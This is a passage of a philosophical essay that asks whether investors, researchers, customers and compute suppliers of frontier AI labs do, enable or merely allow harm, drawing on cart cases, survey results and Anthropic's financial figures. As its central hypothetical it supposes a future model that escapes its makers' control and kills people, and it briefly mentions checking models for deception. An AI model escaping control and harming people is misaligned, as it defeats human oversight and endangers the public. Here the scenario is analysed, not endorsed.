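Carlsmith could ask how much this authority matters to Wilfred when Maria reaches the bridge, apart from the life it protects. It has to matter a great deal if she must die to respect it. Woollard's point about lip service shows that authority over one's body must be strong to count as authority at all, but not that it is important enough for another person to die for it. So the reply identifies something the victim can care about but does not fully explain why the doctrine treats it as so important. But Woollard argues in *Double effect, doing and allowing,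 and the relaxed nonconsequentialist* that anyone who rejects consequentialism needs either this doctrine or a replacement for it. Practical justifications might provide one. The strictness of a duty would then depend on what we gain from holding each other to it, and the ownership of Sue's rock would matter only if a rule that took it into account worked better than one that did not.

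## Enabling harm as a third category

Philosophers who sort every case into doing or allowing harm have never agreed about Remove, in which Sue takes away the rock that would have stopped a rolling cart. In *Responding to Global Poverty*, Barry and Øverland keep "doing" and "allowing" for cases like Push and Stay Back, but treat enabling harm as a third category with its own degree of moral strictness. If they are right, an investor who shows that she does no harm may still be enabling it rather than merely allowing it.

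### Relevant action and a complete causal process

Barry and Øverland sort cases by two conditions. The first, relevant action, holds if the explanation of how someone was relevant to a harm refers to something she did. The second, a complete causal process, holds if an unbroken sequence of events runs from her action to the harm. Someone does harm when both conditions hold, enables harm when only the first holds, and merely allows harm when neither holds.

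They add a case called Dislodge to the earlier ones. A cart stands at the top of the hill, held there only by a rock against its wheel. Sue removes the rock, and the cart rolls down and injures Bill.

| Case | Relevant action | Complete causal process | Sue's relation to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Yes, she pushes the cart | Yes, energy passes from her to the cart and on to Bill | Does harm |
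| Dislodge | Yes, she takes away the rock that holds the cart | Yes, she releases the cart's stored energy | Does harm |
| Remove | Yes, she takes away a rock further down the hill | No | Enables harm |
| Stay Back | No, she fails to put a rock in the way | No | Allows harm |

Sue may move her body in the same way in Dislodge and Remove. But in Dislodge the cart is at rest and she releases the energy that carries it down, like someone opening a dam and flooding the town below, whereas in Remove the cart is already moving and she adds nothing to its motion. If she kicks the rock away into a tree, a complete process runs from her to the tree, but none runs from her through the cart to Bill.

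The point about stored energy helps with the gun and the gallows, the two cases that gave Rickless trouble. Whoever pulls the trigger or the trapdoor lever releases stored energy and therefore does harm. We can say this without deciding when the threat began.

Barry and Øverland developed the account for arguments about world poverty. In *Are trade subsidies and tariffs killing the global poor?*, they asked whether newspaper columnists were right to accuse rich countries of "killing" African farmers with agricultural subsidies. A rich country does harm if it bombs a poor one, or if it pollutes the sea and people in the poor country die from eating the fish. But suppose it subsidises its own farmers, foreign farmers can no longer compete, and some of their compatriots die of poverty as a result. The rich country has acted, but no complete process runs from the subsidy to the deaths. It enables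 the deaths by blocking trade that would have prevented them.

In the pollution case, people catch, sell and eat the fish, so a complete process can evidently include other people's actions. Barry and Øverland don't say when another person's action would make the process incomplete.

### Woollard's bank transfer

Woollard agrees that intact sequences matter but thinks that Barry and Øverland leave both conditions underexplained. Barry and Øverland took the idea of relevant action from Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held that we can ask how someone did a harm but not how she allowed one. Woollard objects that when she fails to pick up the children on time, her husband always asks how it happened, and she might answer that she was struggling with a broken-down car or playing with a puppy. Barry and Øverland avoid this objection by asking how she was *relevant* to the children's being stranded.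 The answer is that she didn't come, which is not something she did. But they give no method for picking out the relevant fact about someone's behaviour, or for telling whether it is a fact about doing something. If a compute supplier's contract with a lab renews automatically, their account doesn't settle whether the relevant fact is that the supplier ran the lab's servers all year or that it did not cancel.

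Woollard's objection to the second condition is more serious. Barry and Øverland describe complete processes in terms of energy, which an agent either transfers or releases. Woollard asks what transfer and release have in common and whether there are other mechanisms. When a registrar marries a couple, a donor sends money by internet banking or a parliament enacts a law, the event can be part of a complete process, but energy and momentum don't explain why. Barry and Øverland set such cases aside because they wanted to analyse only relatively simple ones. That limit is reasonable for examples involving carts, but awkward for anyone who wants to apply the account to investors, whose money reaches a lab by bank transfer, like the donor's.

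Taken strictly, the energy condition would give investors far too easy a defence, because no investor could ever do harm with a payment, simply because of how payments work. Someone who logs in to a stranger's bank account and moves his savings into her own surely does him harm, rather than merely enabling it, even though no energy passes from her to him.

A defender could answer that electronic payments are also physical events, made up of signals in machines that release stored electrical energy. But the telephone call in Bennett's example of the benefactor also releases such energy, and many people count that call as allowing harm. If every use of a telephone or computer counts as releasing energy, the condition no longer separates the cases it was meant to separate.

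Woollard's own repair is better. She keeps the definition of enabling but replaces "complete causal process" with "intact sequence", which Barry and Øverland themselves use to explain the term. On this version, a bank transfer can carry an intact sequence as far as the recipient's account, and the question is whether the sequence continues from there to the harm. In the theft, nothing more has to happen. When money goes to a lab, people there still have to decide what to build, train it and release it. An investor may therefore still be an enabler, but because of those decisions and not because money has no momentum. The repair doesn't explain what keeps a sequence intact. Woollard's theory of that relies partly on who owns what, and Barry and Øverland don't accept it.

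### Giving rise to cost

Distinguishing enabling harm from doing and allowing it matters little unless the duties differ in strictness. Barry and Øverland use the idea of giving rise to cost to explain why they do. A person gives rise to cost when someone else is harmed because of her location, movements or choices. The test is whether the harm would still have happened if she had been absent. Without Sue, the cart in Push would have stayed at the top of the hill, and the rock in Remove would have stopped the cart. In Stay Back, the cart would have hit Bill anyway.

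In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry explains the moral importance of this through what the victim can say. In Push and in Remove, Bill can tell Sue that he would be fine if she had not been around, and that her actions have put him in danger. He cannot say this in Stay Back, where his complaint is only that she didn't help. Barry thinks that the first complaint is a powerful reason to ask more of Sue. (He makes an exception for harms to which more people contribute than were needed.)

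The comparison is with what would happen in the agent's absence, not with the best thing she could have done. In an example from Barry and Øverland, 10,000 people in a poor country die of poverty each year if a rich country refuses to trade with it, 6,000 if the two trade freely, and 2,000 if they adopt a scheme designed to favour the poor. Thomas Pogge, a philosopher of global justice, would say that a rich country that opts for free trade contributes to 4,000 deaths, because it could have chosen the better scheme. Barry and Øverland find this very puzzling, since a country that refuses to trade at all would not count as contributing, even though 10,000 people would die. Compared with the rich country's absence, free trade has not increased the number of deaths, though the country may still be failing in a duty to help.

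It is not always obvious what we should imagine away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes Shelly Kagan's case of a king whose younger brother squanders his inheritance and begs the king for food. The king refuses, and the brother starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have had the throne and plenty to eat. Yet the king merely allows him to die. So we should imagine that the agent is absent from the scene, not that he never existed.

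Even then, the answer depends on what we imagine removing along with her. Bob drives off in the car that shields Victor, and Barry holds that Victor would have been better off without Bob. If Bob owns the car, this is true only if we imagine Bob gone and the car still there. The same difficulty arises with a researcher who makes a lab's models both more powerful and safer. Removing her removes both effects, so whether she gives rise to cost depends on which effect was larger.

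Doing and enabling harm both give rise to cost, so this idea separates them from allowing harm but not from each other. According to Woollard, Barry and Øverland think that how much more an agent must bear depends on how well she can control whether she gives rise to cost, and that people who do harm have more of this control than people who enable it. Their reasoning is presumably that Sue can avoid pushing carts into people just by watching what she does, whereas moving a rock is harmless unless a cart happens to be coming. Duties not to do harm are therefore the strictest, followed by duties not to enable it and then duties to prevent it.

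Barry and Øverland test this order with three cases in which a runaway cart will crush one of your limbs unless you put a heavy rock in its path:

- Allowing: a second cart is heading for Sue. You can use the rock to protect your limb or to save her life, but not both, and you protect your limb.
- Doing: the only spot where the rock will protect you is a ditch in which an innocent person is sitting, and putting it there crushes his skull.
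- Enabling: the rock already lies where it will stop a second cart that is heading for Sue. You take it to protect your limb, and she dies.

They think that you may protect your limb in Allowing but plainly may not in Doing or Enabling, though it is arguably less wrong in Enabling than in Doing. Woollard does not find it at all plain that protecting your limb in Enabling is impermissible.

In *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2015) also concludes that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it, but draws on different cases. Some involve self-defence, and in others people act on a reasonable belief that an obstacle to harm will stay in place or that someone will put one there. The conclusion therefore doesn't rest only on intuitions about cases involving limbs.

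The order looks different when the agent acts to prevent greater harm to others. Suppose a car with one person in it is rolling towards a cliff, and an obstacle will stop it. Barry and Øverland think you may take the obstacle and use it to stop another car with two people in it, although you may not start a process that kills one person to save two. They apply this to trade. A subsidy that prevented 10,000 deaths in one poor country but resulted in 1,000 more in another might well be justified, while killing 1,000 people to save 10,000 would not be. They recognise that some people will resist this conclusion, since the man who loses the obstacle can complain that he was under no threat until you took it.

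So where enabling falls between doing and allowing depends on the person's reason. Barry and Øverland judge it close to doing when she wants to avoid a loss to herself, and close to allowing when she wants to reduce the total harm. People who work at frontier labs give both kinds of reason. If a researcher enables a catastrophe, the value of her shares would be a weak justification for staying, while a well-founded belief that her presence made the catastrophe less likely could be a much stronger one.

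The leniency about greater goods has weak support, however. Lippert-Rasmussen objects that some of the cases philosophers use to equate enabling with allowing are too similar to the trolley problem, in which a bystander can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one. Many people think the bystander may turn it, although doing so kills the one. The fact that an agent may save the greater number in a case like that therefore doesn't show that the agent is doing anything milder than killing. The same doubt applies to the case of the obstacle and the two cars.

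Woollard's remaining criticism is that putting all removals of barriers into one category ignores ownership. The classification no longer separates Bob's taking his own car from his taking Victor's, which on her view is the difference between allowing and doing harm. In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry replies that this difference belongs in the moral assessment instead. Letting someone die when you could save her with almost no sacrifice is far worse than letting her die when saving her would mean losing both legs, but both count as allowing harm. Bob's two acts can likewise differ morally within one category, because taking Victor's car violates Victor's property rights and because Bob would sacrifice more by giving up his own car than by leaving Victor's alone. Barry also follows Bennett in wanting to draw the distinction in objective terms before making moral judgements.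 He says it would be odd to draw it using property rights, which obviously matter morally, and then test whether it matters morally.

This seems right as far as it goes, and it lets people who disagree about who is entitled to what still agree about who enables harm. But we can then infer little from the word "enabler" about how strict the moral constraint on an act is. The term covers both an arms dealer and Bob, who is dying of a snakebite and drives off in his own car.

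### Supplying the means of harm

Barry and Øverland accept that the duty not to enable harm is stricter in some cases than in others, and they list features that affect how strict it is. Ducking makes it less strict. If Sue ducks a bullet and it kills Bill, who was standing behind her, they don't think she was required to stand still and be hit. The absence test fits this judgement well, because the bullet would also have hit Bill if Sue had been somewhere else.

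They also think the duty may become stricter when the harm comes about through other agents' harmful actions, especially when the enabler has given them the means. Their standard example is selling arms to a regime that terrorises its people. The argument for this stricter treatment comes from Barry and Øverland's work on trade. You may not hand a loaded gun to someone whom you have good reason to suspect of planning to kill an innocent person, even if this is the only way to save your own life. But if he is getting the gun elsewhere, and stopping him would result in your death, you may leave him to it. Saving your own life therefore justifies failing to prevent the supply, but not being the supplier. They allow that someone who handed over the gun to save herself might have an excuse, though she would still have acted impermissibly.

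A second example is closer to investment. A country buys oil or minerals from an oppressive regime, which spends the money on its security forces. Barry and Øverland think that you may not buy from someone if you are certain that your money will enable him to kill or terrorise a person who would otherwise be fine, even if you would lose a limb by refusing. They are less sure about buying to save your own life. Subsidies are different, because the farmers who receive them just grow crops and bring them to market. So whether paying someone makes the duty stricter depends on what the recipient goes on to do. Barry repeats the concern about trade in his *Précis of Responding to Global Poverty*, where he describes duties based on enabling as typically much stricter than those based on allowing.

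The comparison with the gun persuasively shows that supplying means is much harder to justify than failing to stop the supply. But Barry and Øverland also need to show that supplying means is worse than other kinds of enabling, which requires comparing it with removing a barrier when the stakes are the same. Suppose Sue can escape a fire only by moving a stray rock that would have stopped a cart, and the cart then kills Bill. If she may move the rock to save her life but may not hand over the gun to save it, then the gunman's involvement makes the duty not to enable harm stricter. That seems plausible, though someone who thinks Sue must leave the rock alone will see no difference between the two cases.

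A deeper problem is that Barry and Øverland's theory seems to predict the opposite. The duty not to enable harm is supposed to be less strict than the duty not to do harm, because enablers have less control over whether harm results. An arms dealer has less control than Sue, since the regime might never use the weapons, whereas the cart is certain to keep rolling. By that reasoning, the dealer's duty should be weaker than Sue's. If it is stronger, something other than control must explain why, and Barry and Øverland don't say what. Perhaps the explanation is that the dealer knowingly takes part in someone else's wrongdoing. Justice Everywhere's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* offers a different explanation, that the sale itself can insult the victims by conveying that their interests count for nothing. That insult would be a separate wrong from enabling the harm, and it depends heavily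 on the buyer being an oppressor.

Both of these explanations work best when the recipient means to hurt people. Frontier labs do not, even on Coxon's account. They are not like subsidised farmers either, if some of their own staff are right about the risk. Barry and Øverland say an arms exporter "had better be sure" that nobody will use the goods to hurt people, which puts the burden of checking on the supplier. A similar demand on a lab's suppliers would be reasonable even though the lab's intentions are good. But it doesn't follow that their duty is as strict as in the gun case, where one may not supply the gun even to save one's own life.

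It is also unclear why the arms dealer counts as an enabler. She has clearly acted, her weapons contain the stored energy that kills people, and a sequence of events leads from the sale to the deaths. Barry and Øverland must think that the regime's decision to fire breaks the sequence, although the decision to eat a fish does not. One difference is that the regime knows what it is doing and the people who eat the fish don't. If knowledge is what matters, investors in a lab whose researchers understood the danger would not count as doing harm, while investors in a lab whose researchers did not understand it might.

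### What people say about the carts

Barry and Øverland's evidence for a third category comes partly from three experiments they ran with Matthew Lindauer. For each experiment, they recruited 240 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read one story about a man called John and an injured man called Tom, and 30 people read each version. The stories were Push, Stay Back, Remove and Interpose. In Interpose, Tom could get out of the cart's way, but John puts down a rock that blocks his escape.

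In the culpable version of each story, John knows that Tom is there and would lose little by leaving the cart or rock alone (or, in Stay Back, by stopping the cart). In the innocent version, he doesn't know about the danger to Tom and nobody could expect him to. The first group chose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm", and the second could also choose "enabling harm". The third group rated their agreement that John should compensate Tom, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (fully).

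| Story | First experiment: chose "allowing" | Second experiment: chose "enabling" | Third experiment: mean agreement on compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, culpable | 17% | 13% | 6.17 |
| Push, innocent | 43% | 53% | 4.87 |
| Interpose, culpable | 40% | 53% | 6.00 |
| Interpose, innocent | 60% | 77% | 2.60 |
| Remove, culpable | 37% | 37% | 5.87 |
| Remove, innocent | 80% | 63% | 2.50 |
| Stay Back, culpable | 90% | 20% | 4.27 |
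| Stay Back, innocent | 93% | 17% | 2.63 |

In the first experiment, answers about Remove and Interpose fell between those about Push and Stay Back, as the researchers had predicted. Answers about Remove depended heavily on what John knew, since 63 percent said that he did harm in the culpable version and only 20 percent in the innocent one. Barry and Øverland's claim that such facts don't change judgements about Push was only partly true. The share who said that John did harm in Push was 83 percent when he was culpable and 57 percent when he was innocent, a statistically significant difference.

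"Enabling" was the most common description of Remove in the second experiment, but only narrowly when John was culpable. Eleven people chose it, ten chose "doing" and nine chose "allowing", which is about what random choice would produce. The responses to the innocent version of Push fit Barry and Øverland's account even less well. Both of their conditions for doing harm hold there, yet just over half of the participants said that John enabled it. They may have used "enabling" as a gentler word for causing harm without being to blame. The word's ordinary meaning could also have misled them. According to one psychological theory that the researchers describe, saying that one thing enables another implies that the first was necessary and that there were other causes too, which is true of a push on a steep hill. The experiment therefore shows that many people find a third word useful, but not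 that they use it for Barry and Øverland's third category.

The third experiment is the most relevant to strictness, because a duty is stricter if breaking it leaves someone owing more. When John was culpable, Remove scored almost as high as Push, and the difference was not statistically significant. When he was innocent, Remove scored about the same as Stay Back. If people thought of enabling as halfway between doing and allowing, Remove should have scored about halfway between Push and Stay Back in both cases.

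This fits the idea that enablers owe less because they have less control. A person who moves a rock without knowing about the cart has little control over whether anyone gets hurt. Someone who can see the cart coming has as much control as someone who pushes it, so this reason for asking less of her no longer applies. If that is right, an investor who has read Hubinger's estimate can't expect much leniency for only enabling harm, while one who put money into a lab years ago without knowing the danger might owe little.

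Rickless would suspect that malice explains the high scores. John knows that Tom will be hurt, could easily leave the rock alone, and takes it away anyway, so participants may have assumed that he wanted Tom hurt. But the culpable John in Stay Back is just as callous, and he scored 4.27, compared with 5.87 for the John in Remove. Callousness may well have raised both scores, but it doesn't explain why participants asked more of the John who moved the rock.

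In the culpable stories, John also both knows the danger and could easily avoid causing it, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two factors. Many researchers at frontier labs know about the danger but would give up a career by leaving, and we can't tell from the experiment how much that would count in their favour. Participants also weren't asked whether it would be permissible for John to take away the rock to save his own arm, or to save two other people, the questions that matter to someone who has not yet contributed. Each story had 30 participants, so the failure to find a difference between Push and Remove is weak evidence that there is none.

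Even a unanimous result would show only what people believe about carts, and they could be wrong. People might also judge investors and suppliers quite differently. In every story the cart was certain to injure Tom, and John never gave someone else money, labour or equipment and left that person to decide how to use it.

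## What money, labour and compute contribute, and how the tests classify them

Frontier labs turn money, labour and compute into a model in several stages. Researchers choose a design, assemble the training data and try out ideas in small experiments. They then pretrain the model, using thousands of chips for weeks or months to adjust its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it predicts the data better. In post-training, staff make the model useful to people, mainly by showing it good examples and rewarding good answers. They test it for dangerous abilities and decide whether to release it. The lab still needs compute after release to run the model.

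Suppose that a later model escapes its makers' control and kills people. Anyone who classifies contributors by their relation to this harmful sequence must first decide whether it began with the model's first hostile act, its release, or the training that gave it dangerous abilities. A coroner explaining why a bridge collapsed would go back to the faulty design, even if traffic had crossed safely for years. By the same reasoning, the harmful sequence began no later than training. If it began with the hostile act instead, almost everyone who built the model or paid for it acted before there was any sequence to start or keep going.

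The contributions are easier to compare if we assume that each made some difference to the outcome and that the lab's own decisions do not interrupt the sequence between contributor and harm. Both assumptions are open to serious challenge.

### Money

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), the offering raised about $93.5 billion, with about $91.6 billion going to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares. In a private sale, seven chip and cloud companies, including NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26.0 billion of shares from Anthropic.

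A shareholder gives a lab money only if she buys new shares from it. Someone who bought a new share in the offering gave Anthropic $83, while someone who bought an identical share on the Nasdaq a week later paid another shareholder. The later purchase could still help the lab indirectly, because demand for the shares supports their price, which makes it cheaper for the lab to raise money later and makes shares more attractive to staff as pay. But one ordinary purchase has almost no effect on the price, so a victim could hardly say that he would have been fine without this buyer.

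An ordinary buyer of existing shares also gains little power to prevent anything. Her share carries one vote, but according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a trust can elect most of the directors. On every test, she is therefore in much the same position as a member of the public, who at most allows harm. Such buyers matter more as a group, since people invest in young companies partly because they expect to sell their shares later. A fund that promised in advance to buy out the early investors would have helped to bring in the original money.

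New investment reaches the lab, but what it pays for has changed. Zinner (2026) reported in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute in the first half of 2025. Customers could not have covered that bill, so investors must have paid for much of it. A year later, compute cost only 55 percent of revenue. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that, before the public offering, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. The early investors helped pay for models that exist today, while those who bought in November mostly added to a reserve.

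A reserve still makes a difference, because a supplier is more likely to build data centres for a customer that can clearly pay. In its filing of 2 November, Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). Eight days later the total was $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months of 30 September (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). The money from the two November share sales would cover payments at that rate for more than a year and a half, even if customers paid nothing. Investors who bought new shares therefore helped Anthropic commit to larger future models, even if it never spends their money.

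On Quinn's test, an investor who buys new shares does harm, because her most direct contribution is an action. Woollard's test also suggests that she does harm, because the money in the lab's account, the chips it pays for and the model that runs on them are all positive facts, so no missing barrier breaks the chain. However, Woollard sets aside cases that run wholly through someone else's independent will. Barry and Øverland would presumably say that the investor, like their arms dealer, enables harm by supplying means to someone else.

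Foot's test does not clearly classify a funder who pays before training starts. She does not set the harmful sequence going, and nothing is yet under way for her to sustain. She removes an obstacle only if a shortage of money counts as one. But then someone who gives a murderer a gun also merely removes an obstacle, his lack of a gun, and on Foot's test would only be allowing the killing. It seems better to admit that Foot's four relations were designed for threats that are already under way or that the agent starts, and do not cover supplying means in advance.

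Some investors attach conditions to their money that reward the lab for growing. Google has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion more, subject to revenue targets and to conditions in certain compute agreements. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity (Zinner).

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, sought influence over safety at OpenAI, then a nonprofit, by recommending a grant to it of $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and shared oversight of its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected this partnership to do more good than the money itself. But the grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything, including more capable models. As a transfer of money,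 every test classifies it the same way as new investment. The board seat could help to justify the grant, and it also gave Karnofsky a power that most funders lack. A funder who can vote against a dangerous project but fails to do so allows harm in a way that a funder with no say cannot.

Anthropic's revenue from customers now more than covers its compute. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the company had $17.0 billion of revenue and spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure. Much of the company's compute goes towards new models. For the first half of the year, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for computing and infrastructure for research and future models. The larger figure probably includes other research costs, since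 Zinner's 55 percent of revenue implies about $9 billion for all compute. Even so, subtracting the cost of serving customers from that $9 billion leaves more than $6 billion of compute.

Barry and Øverland's example of a country that buys oil from an oppressive regime fits customers better than it fits shareholders. A company that pays Anthropic for help with accounting gets a harmless service, but Anthropic can spend the profit on training a more dangerous model, as the regime spends its oil money on security forces. Rijo reports that about 250 customers each brought in more than $10 million over the previous year. Each gave Anthropic more new money than a pension fund that spent the same amount on existing shares, though the fund looks much more like an investor in AI. Customers can also withdraw easily. About 80 percent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and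 Kahn notes that many contracts let customers use less or leave with little or no notice.

OpenAI, by contrast, needed outside finance in 2025 to cover its losses. Its reported costs were $34 billion against revenue of $13.07 billion, and close to half of that spending went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier (Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). Whether an investment pays for a training run or stays in the bank can therefore depend on which lab receives it.

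### Labour

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spends more on compute than on anything else, including staff. But money and chips can be used for almost any model, whereas a pretraining researcher helps determine what this particular model is like. She may choose the training data, write the code that adjusts the weights, or decide which design to scale up, and different choices would have produced different weights. That makes her look like a co-author of the system. On Foot's test, she helps initiate the harmful sequence, and on Quinn's, her most direct contribution is an action. On Barry and Øverland's test, a process runs from her code through the training run to the finished model and what it does.

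Work on a shared project can remain connected to its result even when colleagues make the later decisions. If a colleague's decision were enough to interrupt the sequence, everyone at the lab could point to someone else's decision, and nobody there would do harm even if they had together built the machine that killed people. A pretraining researcher may therefore do harm despite arguably controlling very little, since hundreds of people work on a model and others decide whether to train it at full scale and whether to release it. An investor may be able to say that the lab is a separate agent pursuing its own plans, but a researcher who helps carry out those plans can't say this so easily.

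This doesn't show that every pretraining researcher contributed to every later model, because some experiments fail and some ideas are never tried. How much Coxon contributed to a future catastrophe would depend on whether Anthropic kept using his work.

Staff can also affect models they never work on, by building tools that speed up research. According to Rijo, Anthropic has warned investors that it may "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If AI does more of the research, the people who built the research systems will have contributed to many later models, including some trained after they leave.

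Safety research is harder to classify because the term covers very different jobs. Someone who looks for signs of deception in a finished model is like someone trying to put a rock in the cart's path. If she misses something, she fails to prevent the harm and so allows it, though she may not be at fault. But many safety techniques become part of the product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed this partly to make models follow human wishes, and it also made chatbots far more useful and easier to sell. Under the tests, someone who trains a model this way is as much a co-author as a pretraining researcher. She may have a better justification, but that doesn't change the classification.

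A safety team can also remove a barrier, for example by approving a model's release without doing the required tests. As in Remove, Foot would say that the team allows harm, Quinn that it does harm, and Barry and Øverland that it enables harm. For Woollard, the answer depends on whose barrier it was. If the law requires the tests for the public's protection, the public has a strong claim to the barrier, and the team does harm by removing it. If the lab adopted the tests voluntarily and could have dropped them, the team may only allow harm. Woollard's classification therefore depends on whether the law requires the tests, which seems odd when the tests and the danger are the same.

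Recruiters, lawyers, accountants and cooks also help a lab to operate. A recruiter who persuades a leading researcher to join supplies labour much as an investor supplies money, and her contribution may be large. Without some further condition, Woollard's test classifies the cook as doing harm, which hardly anyone would accept. She feeds the researchers, who then write the code, and every step from lunch to the trained model is a positive fact.

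One could argue that the cook's contribution is too small to count as doing or enabling harm at all. This is a better answer than saying that researchers would eat somewhere else if she left, which may be true but concerns whether someone else would have made the contribution, not what kind of contribution it is. It is also better than saying that lunch is not specific to building AI because she could serve the same meal at a hospital. Money isn't specific to building AI either, so that argument would also excuse an investor who gave a lab a billion dollars. However, none of the tests sets a minimum size for contributions, because one person's push or one missing rock was enough in the cases that philosophers designed them for.

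### Compute

Labs obtain compute in several ways. A chip maker can sell chips outright, and the buyer then decides how to use them. The buyer may be another company, such as SpaceX, which rents its NVIDIA chips to Anthropic. A company can also lease chips to a lab for years. Anthropic is moving towards such leases for its own data centres, where partners will provide land, power and buildings and keep the sites running. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. Finally, a cloud company can run its own machines and let the lab use them. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised three cloud companies minimum payments, due even if it leaves the capacity idle: $44.9 billion to Microsoft, $110.0 billion to Amazon and $121.3 billion to Google.

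A chip maker who sells outright has finished acting before training starts. She does harm on Quinn's test, because the sale was an action and her most direct contribution to the harm. She also does harm on Woollard's test, if the lab's choice to train does not put the case outside the test's scope. She enables harm on Barry and Øverland's account, because her case is close to the arms dealer's. Foot's account does not clearly classify her or an investor who pays in advance.

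A cloud company acts for as long as the lab uses its machines. If the harmful sequence begins with training, the company sustains it by supplying power and working chips, and the sequence would stop if the company switched them off. Foot counts sustaining such a sequence as doing harm. The classification of the same amount of computing can therefore depend on whether the lab received the chips before training or rented them by the hour.

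This difference may matter. If a model starts behaving dangerously during training, the cloud company can switch off the servers, while the chip maker can only warn people. The cloud company is also physically closer to what the model does. When a model sends a message that sets off a catastrophe, the cloud company's electricity passes through its chips to produce that message. On the energy version of Barry and Øverland's account, the cloud company very clearly does harm. Yet their treatment of arms dealers suggests they would call it an enabler.

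But it would be strange if a company could escape a strict duty simply by selling chips instead of renting them out. Suppose a chip seller and a cloud company both know exactly what a lab is planning, and provide it with the same computing power for the same price. Both can foresee the harm equally well. The better view is that they start with equally strict duties not to supply the lab, and the cloud company has an additional duty to stop if the danger becomes clearer. Foot's distinction between sustaining a sequence and supplying its means in advance would then affect a supplier's later duties, but would not make the original sale easier to justify.

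On Quinn's test, a supplier whose contract renews automatically does harm even if all it did this year was fail to cancel. The failure to cancel matters only because it explains why the servers kept running, so running the servers is the more direct contribution. In Quinn's example, a passenger lets a train run because it is taking him where he wants to go. The supplier likewise lets its servers run because it wants to be paid.

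Bennett's count of alternative movements gives a less satisfying result. If a data centre needs constant attention from its staff, most of the other things they could do would let the service fail, so their conduct is positively relevant to the harm. Their conduct becomes negatively relevant if the data centre runs by itself, because the service would continue whatever they did, with few exceptions. It is hard to believe that a cloud company moves from doing harm to allowing it by automating its maintenance.

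A cloud company can physically turn off its machines at any time, but its contract may not allow it to. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the SpaceX arrangement is the only one that either side can end on 90 days' notice. It is worth up to $120.5 billion, and SpaceX can first give notice in January 2027 for one agreement and in March for the other. The cloud contracts with Google and Microsoft run until 2033, and the one with Amazon until 2036. A supplier that broke such a contract could owe a great deal of money. As with the driver who had to cling to a tree to hold back his vehicle, the burden of stopping may help to excuse a supplier but doesn't turn doing harm into allowing it. It also makes the decision to sign more important, because a company that promises ten years of computing is agreeing to supply models whose abilities nobody can yet describe.

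Many of Anthropic's suppliers still have decisions to make, so the banks and data-centre companies involved can't all claim that their part is already done. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments include a right to terminate or depend on conditions such as the supplier securing finance, facilities or regulatory approval. Nearly all of it falls due after September 2027.

Several suppliers also own shares in the lab they supply. Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, and Amazon about $5.0 billion under one signed in April. If a cloud company invests a billion dollars and the lab spends it on that company's servers, the company has in effect provided compute in return for shares. It should be classified and held responsible as a supplier of compute, rather than as an investor whose money merely enables someone else's project.

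### The UN Guiding Principles

Businesses already have an official scheme for questions of this kind. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which distinguish three relations between a business and a harm to people's rights:

- It causes the harm through its own activities. It should then stop, and help to remedy the damage.
- It contributes to the harm, alone or through someone else. It should end its contribution, use whatever leverage it has to reduce the remaining harm, and help with the remedy.
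- The harm is directly linked to its operations, products or services through a business relationship, although it has not contributed. It should use its leverage to prevent or reduce the harm, and consider ending the relationship if that fails, but it need not provide the remedy itself.

In an example from the UN human rights office, a company contributes to harm by giving a government data about internet users that the government uses to prosecute dissidents. The office classifies a bank as directly linked to harm if it lends to a business that then evicts communities in breach of agreed standards. The government in the first example makes its own decision to prosecute, so another agent's choice is not enough on its own to reduce a contribution to a direct link.

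These relations don't match doing, enabling and allowing. "Contributing" covers both a company that helps to build a dangerous product and one that supplies the means to build it, so the scheme does not separate co-authors from suppliers. "Directly linked" also differs from allowing harm. A member of the public who has no business relationship with anyone involved falls outside the scheme, even if they could have stopped the harm. A lender has acted by lending, even when the scheme treats it as only directly linked.

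The most relevant official guidance for investors comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and is addressed to institutional investors (2017). It treats even a minority shareholding as a business relationship, so a pension fund can be directly linked to harm by a company in which it holds shares. An investor with significant managerial control may also contribute to the harm. Under this guidance, responsibility depends on ownership and control, so the pension fund that bought existing shares has a responsibility even though it gave the lab no money. The UN human rights office's technology project, B-Tech, has also published guidance, which encourages investors in technology companies to examine how those companies manage risks to human rights. It covers much more than the funding of frontier labs.

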